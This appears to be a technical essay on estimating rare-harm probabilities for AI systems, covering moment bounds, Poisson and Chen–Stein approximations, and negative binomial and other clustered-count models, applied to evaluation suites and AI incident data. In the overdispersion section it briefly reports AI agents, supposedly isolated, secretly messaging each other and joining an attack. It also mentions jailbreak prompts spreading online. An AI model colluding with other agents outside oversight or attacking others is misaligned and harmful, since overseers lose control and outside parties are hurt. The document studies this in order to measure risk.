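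A function with this property forms a *Chebyshev system* together with 1, p and p². *Tchebycheff systems and extremal problems for generalized moments* (Pinelis, 2011) surveys the theory. When the averages of p and p² are fixed, the function's average is highest for a distribution on two points, one of which is the right-hand end of the interval. It is lowest for a distribution on two points that include the left-hand end. These two distributions are the same for every function with the property. For harm rates, the right-hand end is 1 and the left-hand end is 0, and the mean and variance determine the other points, a and b.

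Queueing theorists studied nearly the same problem decades ago. They needed the *Laplace transform* of a waiting time x, which is the average of e^(−sx) for a chosen number s. When p is small, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), so the chance of no harm in k attempts is approximately the Laplace transform of p at s = k. Eckberg (1977) derived bounds on these transforms in *Sharp Bounds on Laplace-Stieltjes Transforms, with Applications to Various Queueing Problems*. Guljas, Pearce and Pecaric (1998) prove bounds of this kind in *Jensen's inequality for distributions possessing higher moments* by weighting the distribution before applying Jensen's inequality, as above. Given the first two moments, the transform is highest when x takes only two values, zero and the second moment divided by the first. For harm rates, the second value is b.

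They also report Eckberg's surprising result that knowing the third moment as well doesn't lower this maximum, because a vanishingly small probability of an enormous x can make up any shortfall in the third moment. But harm rates can't exceed 1, so for them the third moment does narrow the range of possible probabilities.

### When two moments are enough

For any prompt, the chance of harm in k attempts is at most kp and at least kp − k(k − 1)p²/2. Averaging both expressions over prompts shows that the k-attempt harm probability always lies between

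kμ(1 − (k − 1)b/2) and kμ.

If k × b is 0.1, the two ends of the range differ by at most 5%, whatever the distribution. So the mean and variance are enough when k × b is well below 1. In that case, kμ is already a good estimate, and σ is mainly useful for judging how accurate it is.

In the running example, b is 0.101, so the condition holds for only two or three attempts. A rarer harm with μ = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 10⁻⁵ has the same ratio of standard deviation to mean, but its b is about 0.0001, so kμ is accurate to about 5% even at 1,000 attempts.

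The lower expression is the second-order expansion of the k-attempt probability and uses both moments, but it becomes a poor estimate as k grows. For three attempts in the running example, it gives 0.270%, just below the true range. For ten attempts it gives 0.55%, although no population with this mean and variance has a probability below 0.65%. From 21 attempts on, the estimate is negative, and at 100 attempts it is −40%. The expansion fails because it leaves out terms in p³ and higher powers, which are no longer small for prompts with rates near b.

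### What an evaluation would find in the worst case

All these limits treat μ and σ as known. But as the previous section showed, about 90% of 1,000-prompt evaluations of the diffuse population would miss every prompt that always fails. Those evaluations would give estimates of about 0.0009 for μ and about zero for σ. With these estimates, the formulas give a range that is nearly a single point, at about 59% for 1,000 attempts.

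That figure happens to be right for this population, because most of its risk over 1,000 attempts comes from the ordinary prompts. But the evaluator would also wrongly conclude that no prompt is much riskier than any other. A company that built one of the missed prompts into a product would see harm on every run.

To allow for sampling error, an evaluator can calculate the limits for every pair of μ and σ that is plausible given the data, and report the lowest and highest results. This can make the range much wider. After 1,000 harmless runs on fresh prompts, for example, μ could still be as high as 0.003. At that rate, the chance of harm in another 1,000 attempts could be anything up to 95%.

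### Assuming a single peak

One mild assumption is that the distribution of harm rates has a single peak, with prompts becoming steadily less common on either side. Gauss showed in 1823 that this reduces the largest possible share of prompts in the tail. If the peak is at zero and the average of p² is τ², the share of prompts with rates of at least t is at most 4τ²/(9t²), provided t is large enough. This is four-ninths of the Chebyshev bound.

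Vysochanskij and Petunin later proved a version for distances from the mean, so the position of the peak no longer matters. Ion and colleagues give the one-sided form, which is four-ninths of Cantelli's limit for thresholds at least 1.29 standard deviations above the mean. In the running example, it reduces the largest possible share of prompts with rates of 0.101 or more from 0.99% to 0.44%.

The worst case under this assumption is less artificial than Cantelli's. According to *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024), it puts some of the probability at a single value and spreads the rest uniformly over an interval. In the worst case for the 0.101 threshold, 98.7% of prompts have a harm rate of zero, and the other 1.3% have rates spread evenly between zero and about 0.15. A third of that 1.3% are above 0.101.

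A single peak does much less to narrow the k-attempt range. Any distribution with its peak at zero is a mixture of uniform stretches that start at zero, so the argument from Jensen's inequality also works for the lengths of those stretches. It gives these limits:

| Attempts | Any shape | Single peak at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65% to 0.91% | 0.66% to 0.87% |
| 100 | 0.99% to 8.6% | 1.2% to 8.1% |
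| 1,000 | 0.99% to 59% | 1.3% to 52% |

If the peak can be anywhere, the chance of harm in 1,000 attempts can still reach at least 57%. This happens when 99.97% of prompts have a rate of 0.00085 and the rest have rates spread evenly between 0.00085 and 1. The assumption of a single peak may also be false. If a model almost always refuses some prompts and almost always complies with others, the distribution of rates has two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1.

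### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed a similar approach called *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a full distribution of beliefs about the failure probability before testing, and updates it with the test results. The evidence rarely justifies every detail of a prior, so a conservative assessor specifies only the well-supported parts, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the result least favourable to the software.

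Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered an expert who states a failure probability and a degree of confidence in it. Suppose the expert is 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. In the remaining 10% of cases it could be as high as 1, so the overall chance of failure on the next run could be as high as 10.009%. The expert's doubt contributes 10 percentage points of this figure.

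Testing helps because it makes the most extreme possibilities less likely. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give exact formulas for an assessor who assigns probabilities to ranges of the failure rate but not to values within each range. Before any test, the expert's claim guarantees only an 81.4% chance that the next 1,000 runs will all be failure-free. If the software first completes 1,000 runs without failing, the guaranteed chance for the following 1,000 rises to 88.1% under their formula.

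The prior that gives this result puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.0001 and the other 10% at about 0.00082. A rate near 1 would no longer be the worst choice, because software that bad would almost certainly have failed the test. A rate close to 0.0001 wouldn't be the worst choice either, because it poses little danger. Software with a rate of 0.00082 has a 44% chance of passing the test and then a 56% chance of failing in the next 1,000 runs.

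The worst-case priors in this work also put all their probability on a few isolated points, and Salako and Muhammad stress that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim being assessed. Likewise, no single pessimistic distribution of harm rates covers both the chance of any harm and the chance of many. The diffuse population gives the highest chance of any harm in 1,000 attempts. But when one product runs the same prompt 1,000 times, the chance of fifty or more harms is 1% for the concentrated population and 0.01% for the diffuse one.

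Their results assume that runs are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite related work in which small departures from independence greatly changed the conservative answer.

### Are the worst cases too implausible to matter?

These limits are useful because the distance between them and an ordinary estimate shows how much of that estimate comes from assumptions other than the mean and variance. An evaluator might reasonably call them artificial, since no real model has prompts with exactly two harm rates. Salako and Muhammad likewise accept that their worst-case priors don't describe what an assessor believes.

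Sometimes there are good grounds for those assumptions. Suppose an evaluator again wants the chance of fifty or more harms in 1,000 runs, but uses a fresh prompt for each run. The number of harms has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so Cantelli's inequality allows a probability of up to one in 2,400. The actual probability is below 10⁻⁶⁵. The whole difference comes from the runs being independent, which the evaluator can ensure by drawing each prompt separately.

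In other cases, people assume a normal distribution mostly for convenience. Ion and colleagues discuss a test on which one group scores higher than another, with scores normally distributed in both. The chance that a random member of the higher group scores below a random member of the lower group is 0.027%. If we assume only that the difference in scores has a single peak, with the same mean and variance, the chance could be as high as 3.4%. With no assumption about shape, it could be as high as 7.7%. The chance could therefore be more than a hundred times higher without the normal assumption, and there are few data in that part of the distribution to check it.

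Repeated attempts at a prompt are closer to this second case. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes the common practice of assuming either a limited number of distinct rates or a standard family such as the beta distribution, because the counts alone don't determine the full distribution. In the running example, a beta distribution with the right mean and variance gives a 4.2% chance of harm in 1,000 attempts. The mean and variance are just as consistent with 1% or 59%, so the case for 4.2% depends on separate evidence that harm rates follow a beta distribution.

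## When counts of rare harms follow a Poisson distribution

When there are many runs, each unlikely to cause harm, and they hardly affect each other, the number of harms approximately follows a Poisson distribution. An evaluator can then estimate a tail probability from the mean number of harms alone, whereas without independence the mean and variance of the harm rates do not determine it. Mathematicians have proved limits on the approximation's error.

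To see where the distribution comes from, suppose that n independent runs each cause harm with a small probability p, and let λ = np be the expected number of harms. Start from any particular set of k harmful runs. Any of the other n − k runs could be an extra harmful one, and making it harmful multiplies the probability by about p. This counts each set of k + 1 harmful runs k + 1 times, once for each run that could have been the extra one. So, as long as k is much smaller than n,

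P(k + 1 harms) ≈ P(k harms) × λ/(k + 1).

Only a Poisson count satisfies this relation exactly. The argument also works when the runs have different probabilities, provided that none is large, because leaving out a few runs hardly changes the total. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990), in *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*, extend the intuition to dependent events. If each event is unlikely and affects only a few others, the total should behave much as if the events were independent.

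### Error limits for independent runs

Most results measure the error by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distribution of the true count is within 0.001 of a Poisson distribution, the Poisson probability of any event, such as "no harms" or "five or more harms", is off by at most 0.001.

Suppose independent runs have harm probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, which add up to λ. Le Cam proved in 1960 that the total variation distance between the distribution of the number of harms and a Poisson distribution with mean λ is at most p₁² + … + pₙ². This can be proved by pairing each run i with a Poisson count of mean pᵢ. Arratia and colleagues show how to generate the two together so that they differ with probability at most pᵢ². The Poisson counts add up to a Poisson count with mean λ, and this total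 can differ from the number of harms only if at least one pair differs.

For 1,000 runs at μ = 0.001, the limit is 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001. But the sum of squares grows with the number of runs, and at a million runs it reaches 1, which no distance can exceed. Le Cam's other limit, 8/λ times the sum of squares, avoids this problem but requires every p to be at most 1/4. Barbour and Hall found a sharper limit in 1984, which *On Poisson approximations for the Ewens sampling formula* (2017) gives as

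(1 − e^(−λ))/λ × (p₁² + … + pₙ²).

They also proved that the distance is at least 1/32 × min(1, 1/λ) times the sum of squares, so nobody can improve their limit by more than a constant factor.

| Distance from a Poisson count, μ = 0.001 | 1,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Le Cam, sum of squares | at most 0.001 | at most 1 |
| Le Cam, 8/λ × sum of squares | at most 0.008 | at most 0.008 |
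| Barbour–Hall, upper | at most 0.00063 | at most 0.001 |
| Barbour–Hall, lower | at least 0.00003 | at least 0.00003 |
| Actual distance | 0.00028 | 0.00024 |

The actual error of the Poisson approximation depends mainly on the probability of harm on each run and hardly changes with the number of runs. Chen and Röllin (2013), in *Approximating dependent rare events*, call this the remarkable feature of the earliest such result, which Prohorov proved in 1953 for events with equal probabilities.

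The table assumes that each run draws a fresh prompt, so every run has the same 0.001 chance of harm. In a fixed test suite, each prompt keeps its own harm rate. If 1,000 prompts have the mean and standard deviation of the running example, their squared harm rates sum to 1,000 × (μ² + σ²) = 0.101, and the Barbour–Hall limit is 0.064. In general, the limit for a fixed suite is (1 − e^(−λ)) × b, where b is the harm-weighted rate. The Poisson distribution is therefore guaranteed to fit well only if the prompts that cause harm each do so rarely.

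### Dependent runs and the Chen–Stein method

In 1975, Louis Chen adapted Charles Stein's method for the normal distribution to Poisson counts. The *Chen–Stein method* starts from the relation above, that (k + 1) × P(k + 1) equals λ × P(k) for every k. If a count nearly satisfies this relation, its distribution must be nearly Poisson, and the method uses the size of the mismatch to set an upper limit on the total variation distance.

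If we pick a harm at random from a long record and count all the harms in the same period, the average count is λ + variance/λ, where λ is the mean count per period. This is higher than λ because periods with many harms are more likely to be picked. For a Poisson count, the variance equals the mean, so the average is λ + 1, which is the chosen harm plus as many others as an ordinary period has. If harms arrive in clusters, the average number of other harms is greater than λ. The ratio of variance to mean is called the *dispersion index*, and it is 1 for a Poisson count.

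Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1989), in *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations*, put Chen's results into a form that is easy to apply. For each run, the evaluator chooses a *neighbourhood*, made up of the run itself and any others that it strongly depends on. The error then depends on three sums, which have nothing to do with the harm-weighted rate b:

- b₁ measures the size of the neighbourhoods. For every run and every member of its neighbourhood, including the run itself, it adds the product of their harm probabilities.
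- b₂ measures how often neighbouring runs cause harm together. For every run and every other member of its neighbourhood, it adds the probability that both cause harm.
- b₃ measures dependence beyond the neighbourhoods. For every run, it adds the average amount by which the results outside the neighbourhood change that run's probability of harm.

The distance from a Poisson count is at most

(b₁ + b₂)(1 − e^(−λ))/λ + b₃ × min(1, 1.4/√λ).

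The paper's bound is twice this amount because its definition of distance is twice the usual one. The error in the probability of no harms is at most (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)(1 − e^(−λ))/λ.

An evaluator can calculate b₁ and b₂ from the probabilities of single harms and pairs of harms. Calculating b₃ generally requires much more information, but b₃ is zero if each run is independent of everything outside its neighbourhood, which is often clear from the design of a test. In that case b₂ − b₁ equals the variance of the count minus its mean, which explains the paper's title. The count can approach a Poisson distribution even if its higher moments grow without limit, as the average of the cubed count does in one example about matching random sequences.

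Anthropic's influence-operations suite, with ten conversations from each of sixteen scenarios, makes a good test case. Suppose again that harm rates vary between scenarios as in the running example and that the ten conversations from a scenario share a rate. Each conversation's neighbourhood is its scenario, and b₃ = 0 if the scenarios are independent. Then

- λ = 160 × 0.001 = 0.16
- b₁ = 160 × 10 × μ² = 0.0016
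- b₂ = 160 × 9 × (μ² + σ²) = 0.145

The Poisson approximation gives a 14.8% chance of at least one harm, with an error bound of 13.6 percentage points. For any distribution of harm rates with this mean and variance, the true chance is between 9.9% and 13.6%, so the error is at most 4.9 points. The bound is correct but too loose to be much help.

For groups of g runs that share a harm rate, the limit is (1 − e^(−λ)) × (gμ + (g − 1)b). The term (g − 1)b is the expected number of further harms in a group after one harm, and it has to be well below 1. In the running example, it is 0.1 for pairs of runs and 0.9 for groups of ten.

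The limit can also be much larger than the actual error when the approximation is excellent. Arratia and colleagues apply it to shared birthdays. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, each with a 1/365 chance of sharing a birthday, so λ = 0.693 and the Poisson chance of no shared birthday is 0.500, compared with an exact chance of 0.493. If the neighbourhood of a pair contains every pair that includes either person, the limit is 0.116, about sixteen times the actual error.

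The mean and variance of the count are not enough by themselves to show that it is close to Poisson, despite the paper's title. Suppose that on half of all days two of the day's 1,000 runs, chosen at random, cause harm, and on the other days none do. The mean and variance are both 1, so the dispersion index is 1. But the chance of any harm on a given day is 50%, instead of the 63% a Poisson distribution gives, and three harms never occur on the same day. Comparing runs two at a time would not expose the problem either, because two given runs are both harmful with probability 0.000001001, compared with 0.000001 if they were independent. Arratia and colleagues show how to build such an example from any bounded count whose mean and variance are equal. The dependence shows up in b₃, which is about 2 here if each run is its own neighbourhood, because the other 999 results determine the last one.

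### Harms that encourage or prevent each other

Choosing neighbourhoods is unnecessary if all the dependence runs in one direction. Barbour, Holst and Janson developed this approach in a 1992 book. They call events *negatively related* if the occurrence of one never makes the others more likely, in any combination. A product that closes an account after its first harmful output would have this effect on the runs in that account. Daly and Johnson (2017), in *Relaxation of monotone coupling conditions*, give the limit on the distance for negatively related events as

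(1 − e^(−λ)) × (1 − variance/λ).

Independent runs satisfy the condition too, and for them this is the same as the Barbour–Hall limit.

Events are *positively related* if the occurrence of one never makes the others less likely. Runs that share an unknown harm rate are an example, since one harm is evidence that the rate is high. If there are n such runs with equal probabilities, the limit is

(1 − e^(−λ)) × (variance/λ − 1 + 2λ/n).

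For unequal probabilities, Chen and Röllin replace 2λ/n with 2/λ times the sum of the squared probabilities and use a slightly larger leading factor, min(1, λ). In both directions, the error depends mainly on how far the dispersion index is from 1. For the influence-operations suite, the limit is 0.133, close to the 0.136 from the neighbourhood method.

An evaluator can apply these limits to daily totals without knowing which runs share a cause, but has to assume a direction for the dependence between runs. That assumption fails in the example with two harms on half of all days, where one harm guarantees a second but two rule out a third, so the runs are neither positively nor negatively related. For harms that clearly cluster, other distributions may fit better, such as the negative binomial, for which *Stein's method for negative binomial and hyper-negative-binomial laws, with applications*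 (2026) derives similar limits.

### Errors larger than the tail

A Poisson count with mean 1 is ten or more with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. For 1,000 fresh prompts, the Barbour–Hall limit on the error is 0.00063, over five thousand times larger. The limit therefore allows the chance of ten or more harms to be anywhere from zero to about one in 1,600. In this example, the limit exceeds the Poisson tail probability at every threshold from six harms up. Liu and Xia (2019) observe in *On moderate deviations in Poisson approximation* that such limits are usually of no use for tail probabilities for this reason.

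The distribution of real counts can be close to Poisson overall but have a much higher probability of extreme values. Suppose that the number of harms in a period is Poisson with mean 1, except that a shared failure, such as a faulty update, occurs once in 10,000 periods on average and causes 50 extra harms. The shared failure raises the mean by 50/10,000 = 0.005 and the variance by about 50²/10,000 = 0.25. It raises the chance of ten or more harms about 900-fold, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The total variation distance between the distributions with and without the shared failure is still at most 0.0001, because the counts differ in only one period in 10,000 on average. Refitting the Poisson distribution to the new mean of 1.005 raises its probability of ten or more harms only to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

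Daly and Johnson analyse a similar case by adding a rare catastrophe that infects everyone to an epidemic model in which the number of people who escape infection is approximately Poisson. If the catastrophe is rare enough, their limit on the approximation's error stays of the same order as without it. The approximation can therefore remain good overall, but it may still be a poor guide to the probability of the catastrophe.

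Much milder clustering also affects the far tail. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 500 fresh prompts run twice each. Each prompt causes two harms with probability μ² + σ² = 0.000101 and exactly one with probability 0.0018, so μ and σ determine the whole distribution of the count. The table compares this case with the shared failure.

| | Poisson, mean 1 | 500 prompts, two runs each | Poisson plus shared failure |
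|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion index | 1 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 3 or more harms | 8.0% | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| 5 or more harms | 0.37% | 0.59% | 0.38% |
| 10 or more harms | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

With two runs per prompt, the Poisson probability is about 10% too low at three harms and too low by a factor of nearly nine at ten, because ten harms are much more likely when a few prompts contribute two each. With the shared failure, the Poisson distribution is almost perfect up to five harms, so a good fit at ordinary counts is no evidence of a good fit at ten.

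### Relative error in the far tail

When a probability is tiny, the useful measure of an estimate's accuracy is its *relative error*, or how far the ratio of the true probability to the estimate is from 1. *Stein's method for steady-state diffusion approximations* (2017) makes the same point about queues. Results on relative error exist for Poisson counts, but they are much harder to prove when events are dependent.

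Liu and Xia prove that, for independent runs, the Poisson distribution overstates the chance of k or more harms whenever k is at least λ + √λ, which is one Poisson standard deviation above the mean. Poisson estimates in that range are therefore conservative. For ten harms in 1,000 fresh prompts, the true probability is 3.6% below the Poisson value.

They also give an upper bound on the overstatement, with explicit constants. At p = 0.001, the bound is too weak to be informative about ten harms. For 100,000 runs at p = 0.00001, which have the same mean, it guarantees that the true probability is at most 1.7% below the Poisson value.

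Chen, Fang and Shao (2012), in *Moderate deviations in Poisson approximation*, show that the relative error is at most a constant times p(1 + ξ²), where p is the largest harm probability of any run and ξ = (k − λ)/√λ is the number of standard deviations between the mean λ and the threshold k. The result applies only while p(1 + ξ²) is small, and the paper does not specify its constants. Ten harms at λ = 1 is nine standard deviations above the mean, so p(1 + ξ²) is 0.082 when p = 0.001. If p is larger, the Poisson distribution can be badly off even at moderate thresholds. For very many independent runs with p = 0.1, a formula from Liu and Xia puts the true chance of a count three standard deviations above the mean at 61% of the Poisson value.

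According to *Large deviation inequalities for sums of indicator variables* (2016), any Chernoff bound, a standard type of upper limit on the tail of a sum of independent events, also holds for negatively related harms. With a mean of 1, the simplest such bound on the chance of ten or more harms is e⁹/10¹⁰, or 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. This is about seven times the Poisson value but still small enough to be useful, unlike the total variation limit.

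The relative error of the Poisson approximation is hardest to bound when harms cluster. Chen and colleagues have a theorem for events with small neighbourhoods, but it requires a bound on the expected number of neighbouring pairs of harms, given a high total. If one harm makes its neighbours likely, a high total will usually consist of clusters, and that bound will be large. They describe it as a challenge to replace this condition with one that uses only single and pairwise probabilities. The mean and variance therefore have not been shown to control relative error, although they do control absolute error.

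They verified the condition for one simple kind of cluster, two consecutive successes in a long series of trials. When the expected number of these pairs is around 1, their result covers thresholds up to order n^(1/6) standard deviations above the mean, where n is the number of trials. For a million trials, n^(1/6) is only 10, and the unspecified constants could make the usable range smaller.

### A checklist for evaluators

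Before using a Poisson distribution for the chance of many harms, an evaluator should check four conditions.

1. *Each run has a small chance of harm.* Data can test this. For fresh prompts, the relevant chance is μ, and a Clopper–Pearson limit covers it. For a fixed suite, the evaluator also needs b, which requires repeated runs, and a sample can easily miss a prompt that always fails.

2. *Dependence stays within small groups.* Data can test the groups that an evaluator thinks of, such as runs that share a prompt, a scenario or a model version. They can't rule out a common cause that nobody has thought of or that hasn't yet occurred. The evidence for this condition has to come mostly from how the system works, for example whether one update reaches every user at once.

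3. *The dispersion index is near 1.* Counts from many periods can test this directly, though not quickly. For Poisson counts, the standard error of the estimated index is about √(2/N) after N periods, so an index of 1.10 is two standard errors above 1 only after about 800 periods. Rare shared failures are harder to detect. In the example above, 90% of records covering 1,000 periods would contain no shared failure and would usually give an index close to 1. A record with one such failure would give an index of about 3.3.

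4. *The threshold is not far above the mean.* This takes only arithmetic. The evaluator can compare the Poisson tail probability with the limit on its error, and with the plausible frequency of a shared failure large enough to reach the threshold.

The frequency of shared failures is usually the least well-supported part of the estimate. If an evaluator has watched a system for 1,000 days without a shared failure, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.3% of days. The Poisson estimate for ten or more harms in a day is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 25,000 years. To defend that estimate, the evaluator would need reasons from outside the data to believe that large shared failures are even rarer than that.

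## Choosing a distribution for clustered harms

Counts of harms often have a higher variance than a Poisson count with the same mean. Statisticians call this *overdispersion*, and it usually means that harms share causes and arrive in clusters. The shared cause may be a faulty release, or a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and spreads online, so thousands of people try it in the same week. Harms can also cluster because AI agents influence one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a July test and joined the same attack on another company.

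Even weak dependence matters when there are many runs. The variance of a total includes a contribution from every pair of runs, and 1,000 runs form almost 500,000 pairs. If each run has a 0.001 chance of harm, a correlation of only 0.001 between each pair doubles the variance of the number of harms.

Suppose a company counts the harms its product causes each day and finds a mean of 2 and a variance of 10, so the dispersion index is 5. By the formula in the previous section, a harm picked at random occurs on the same day as 2 + 10/2 − 1 = 6 others on average, compared with 2 for a Poisson count with the same mean.

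### Two ways to build a clustered count

One option is a *mixed Poisson* distribution, in which each day's count is Poisson but the rate varies from day to day. The variance of the count is then the average rate plus the variance of the rate, so the company's figures imply a rate with mean 2 and variance 8. This distribution suits causes that make many runs riskier at once, such as a faulty release.

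The other construction starts with clusters. The number of clusters in a day is Poisson with mean c, and each cluster contains a random number of harms, S. The count then has

mean = c × (average of S) and variance = c × (average of S²).

The dispersion index is therefore the average of S² divided by the average of S, the same form as the harm-weighted rate b. It equals the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen harm belongs to. For the company, that size is five. This *compound Poisson* distribution suits causes that produce separate bursts of harm, such as a circulating prompt.

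Daily counts alone can't always show which construction is right, because some distributions arise from both. But the choice affects the variance over longer periods. If the seven days of a week are independent, the weekly count has a mean of 14 and a variance of 70. If the rate instead varies between weeks but stays constant within each week, the variance is 14 + 49 × 8 = 406. An evaluator who wants a weekly or monthly tail probability should therefore calculate the variance from weekly or monthly totals, not scale up the daily variance.

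### Fitting the negative binomial

The most common choice for overdispersed counts is the *negative binomial* distribution. It is a mixed Poisson distribution whose rate follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. If the gamma distribution has mean m and shape r, its variance is m²/r. Adding the Poisson variance gives m + m²/r for the count, so the two-moment fit is

r = mean²/(variance − mean).

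For the company, the shape parameter is r = 4/(10 − 2) = 0.5. A small shape parameter means the rate is close to zero on most days and very high on a few. If the variance is no larger than the mean, a negative binomial distribution cannot fit.

The probabilities follow from the chance of no harm:

P(0) = (r/(r + m))ʳ

P(k + 1) = P(k) × m/(m + r) × (k + r)/(k + 1).

Here the chance of a day with no harms, P(0), is 44.7% under the negative binomial. At high counts, each extra harm multiplies the probability by almost m/(m + r) = 0.8. For a Poisson count, going from k to k + 1 harms multiplies the probability by m/(k + 1), which keeps falling towards zero as k grows. The chance of 20 or more harms in a day is 0.30% for the negative binomial and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a Poisson count with the same mean.

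In the running example, if a product runs one randomly chosen prompt 1,000 times, the number of harms has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 101, so the same fit gives an r of about 0.01. The fitted chance of fifty or more harms is 0.57%, which is between the chances for the concentrated population (1%) and the diffuse one (0.01%).

More elaborate fitting methods may not improve much on the moment formula. Svensson (2025), in *Negative binomial regression and inference using a pre-trained transformer*, simulated 10,000 comparisons between two groups of three counts each. The moment estimates were as accurate as maximum likelihood and about 1,000 times faster to compute. Based on textbooks, one would expect the moment method to need 10–30% more data. However, both methods estimated the means better than the dispersion, and all the simulated counts came from negative binomials, mostly with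 mild overdispersion. Svensson drew 1/r from a distribution with a median of about 0.14, and fewer than one in 200 draws would reach the company's value of 2.

Error in the variance is a serious problem for counts as clustered as the company's. If the counts follow a negative binomial, the variance estimated from 100 days of data has a standard error of about 3.8. With the mean kept at 2, increasing the variance from one standard error below the estimate (6.2) to one above it (13.8) raises the fitted chance of 20 or more harms from 0.04% to 0.7%.

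### Six distributions with the same mean and variance

An evaluator who knew the mean and variance exactly would still have to choose a distribution. The six distributions below all have a mean of 2 and a variance of 10.

| Distribution | How harms arise | No harm in a day | 20 or more harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson inverse Gaussian | Rate follows an inverse Gaussian curve | 36.8% | 0.45% |
| Generalized Poisson | Each harm sets off 0.55 further harms on average | 40.9% | 0.38% |
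| Negative binomial | Rate follows a gamma curve | 44.7% | 0.30% |
| Neyman type A | 0.5 clusters a day, with Poisson sizes averaging 4 | 61.2% | 0.068% |
| Clusters of exactly five | 0.4 clusters a day | 67.0% | 0.078% |
| Rate of 0 or 6 | Rate is 6 on one day in three, otherwise 0 | 66.7% | 0.00017% |

Under the negative binomial, a day with 20 or more harms occurs about once a year. If each day's rate is either 0 or 6, such a day occurs about once in 1,600 years, because 20 harms are very unlikely even at a rate of 6. If harms come in clusters of exactly five, four clusters on the same day are enough. Cantelli's inequality allows a chance of up to 3.0% per day, which is higher than the chance under any of these distributions.

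The generalized Poisson distribution describes harms that set off other harms, as when one agent's failure misleads the next agent. An average of 0.89 harms a day start on their own. Every harm, whether it started on its own or was caused by another, causes a Poisson number of further harms with mean 0.55. The average chain therefore contains 2.2 harms. If each harm caused one or more others on average, the expected total would be infinite.

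The first three distributions are fairly close, which agrees with published comparisons. Joe and Zhu (2005), in *Generalized Poisson distribution*, compared the generalized Poisson with the negative binomial at equal means and variances and found only slight differences in many situations. They also proved that the generalized Poisson is itself a mixed Poisson distribution, so counts from a chain reaction can look like counts from a varying rate. The differences were sometimes larger when they added extra zeros to both distributions and matched the chance of a zero as well as the mean and variance. An evaluator might add zeros this way if a product is idle on some days.

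*On modeling count data* (2008) extends the comparison to the Poisson inverse Gaussian. With a small mean and little overdispersion, all three distributions are nearly the same. With larger means, the negative binomial has a lighter tail than the other two. The three are hard to distinguish using data when counts and overdispersion are small, and relatively easy to distinguish when overdispersion is large.

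Distributions that agree at one threshold can disagree at higher ones. For the company, the probability of 20 or more harms is 1.3 times as high under the generalized Poisson as under the negative binomial. For 40 or more harms, it is 3.5 times as high.

### A test against extreme outbreaks

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with superspreading, in which one infected person infects many others. They often model the number of people each case infects with a negative binomial distribution. For the SARS coronavirus, earlier studies estimated a shape parameter of about 0.16, which implies that most infected people infect nobody and a few infect many. *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed* (Wong and Collins, 2020) tests whether this model also describes the largest events.

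Wong and Collins searched the literature for events in which one person directly infected more than six others, and found 45 for SARS-CoV-2 and 15 for the original SARS virus. The average event had 19.7 infections and the largest had 187. In a negative binomial, the chance of such events falls exponentially with their size. Wong and Collins found instead that the chance of more than t infections fell roughly as t^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. Doubling t would then reduce the chance by only a half to three-quarters, however large t already was.

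An average can hide this difference. Wong and Collins compared the data with a negative binomial that had a mean of 3 and a shape of 0.1. Under that model, events with more than six infections would average about 22 infections, slightly above the observed average, but the largest of 60 such events would reach 187 infections only about 2% of the time.

The variance may also be meaningless, because in theory it is infinite when α is below 2. The variance calculated from data then tends to keep growing as more events come in, and a fit by mean and variance would depend mostly on the largest event so far. *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions* concludes that these findings invalidate the negative binomial for both viruses.

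The main weakness of the evidence is that researchers are more likely to publish a large outbreak than a small one. Wong and Collins added random errors to the event sizes and removed up to ten events at a time, and the estimated tail stayed heavy enough to imply an infinite variance, but neither check corrects for selective publication. The heavy tail they also found in South Korean contact-tracing data on 5,165 cases is more reassuring. However, their estimates of the tail's heaviness ranged more widely for that dataset and for an enlarged list of events, and the lower estimates are compatible with a finite variance. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust a negative binomial far beyond the data, but weaker support for an infinite variance.

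### Counts of AI incidents

Evaluators can fit these distributions to real counts from public databases of AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases mostly from the media. The incidents occurred over 128 months, from July 2014 to February 2025. No month had more than four, and 57% had none.

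Counting incidents by the month in which they happened gives a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. (Dividing 75 by 128 gives 0.59, so the mean presumably includes the correction for late reports.) The dispersion index is 1.2, about 1.7 standard errors above 1. Part of the excess variance comes from an upward trend, because a rising average makes early and late months differ even if incidents are independent. In the fitted model, the expected number of incidents grew by 44% every 37 months, which by itself would explain over a third of the excess.

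Abraham and colleagues fitted Poisson and negative binomial models that both included this trend. The log probability of the data was −132.49 for the Poisson model and −132.39 for the negative binomial, so they reasonably concluded that a Poisson process describes the series well. The negative binomial scores slightly better on their model comparison criterion, which penalises extra parameters, but the published scores omit the penalty for its dispersion parameter. With that penalty included, the Poisson model would score better.

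The two distributions still imply quite different tails. Leaving out the trend and matching only the mean and variance gives:

| | Observed | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months with no incident | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Months with five or more | none | 0.05% | 0.23% |

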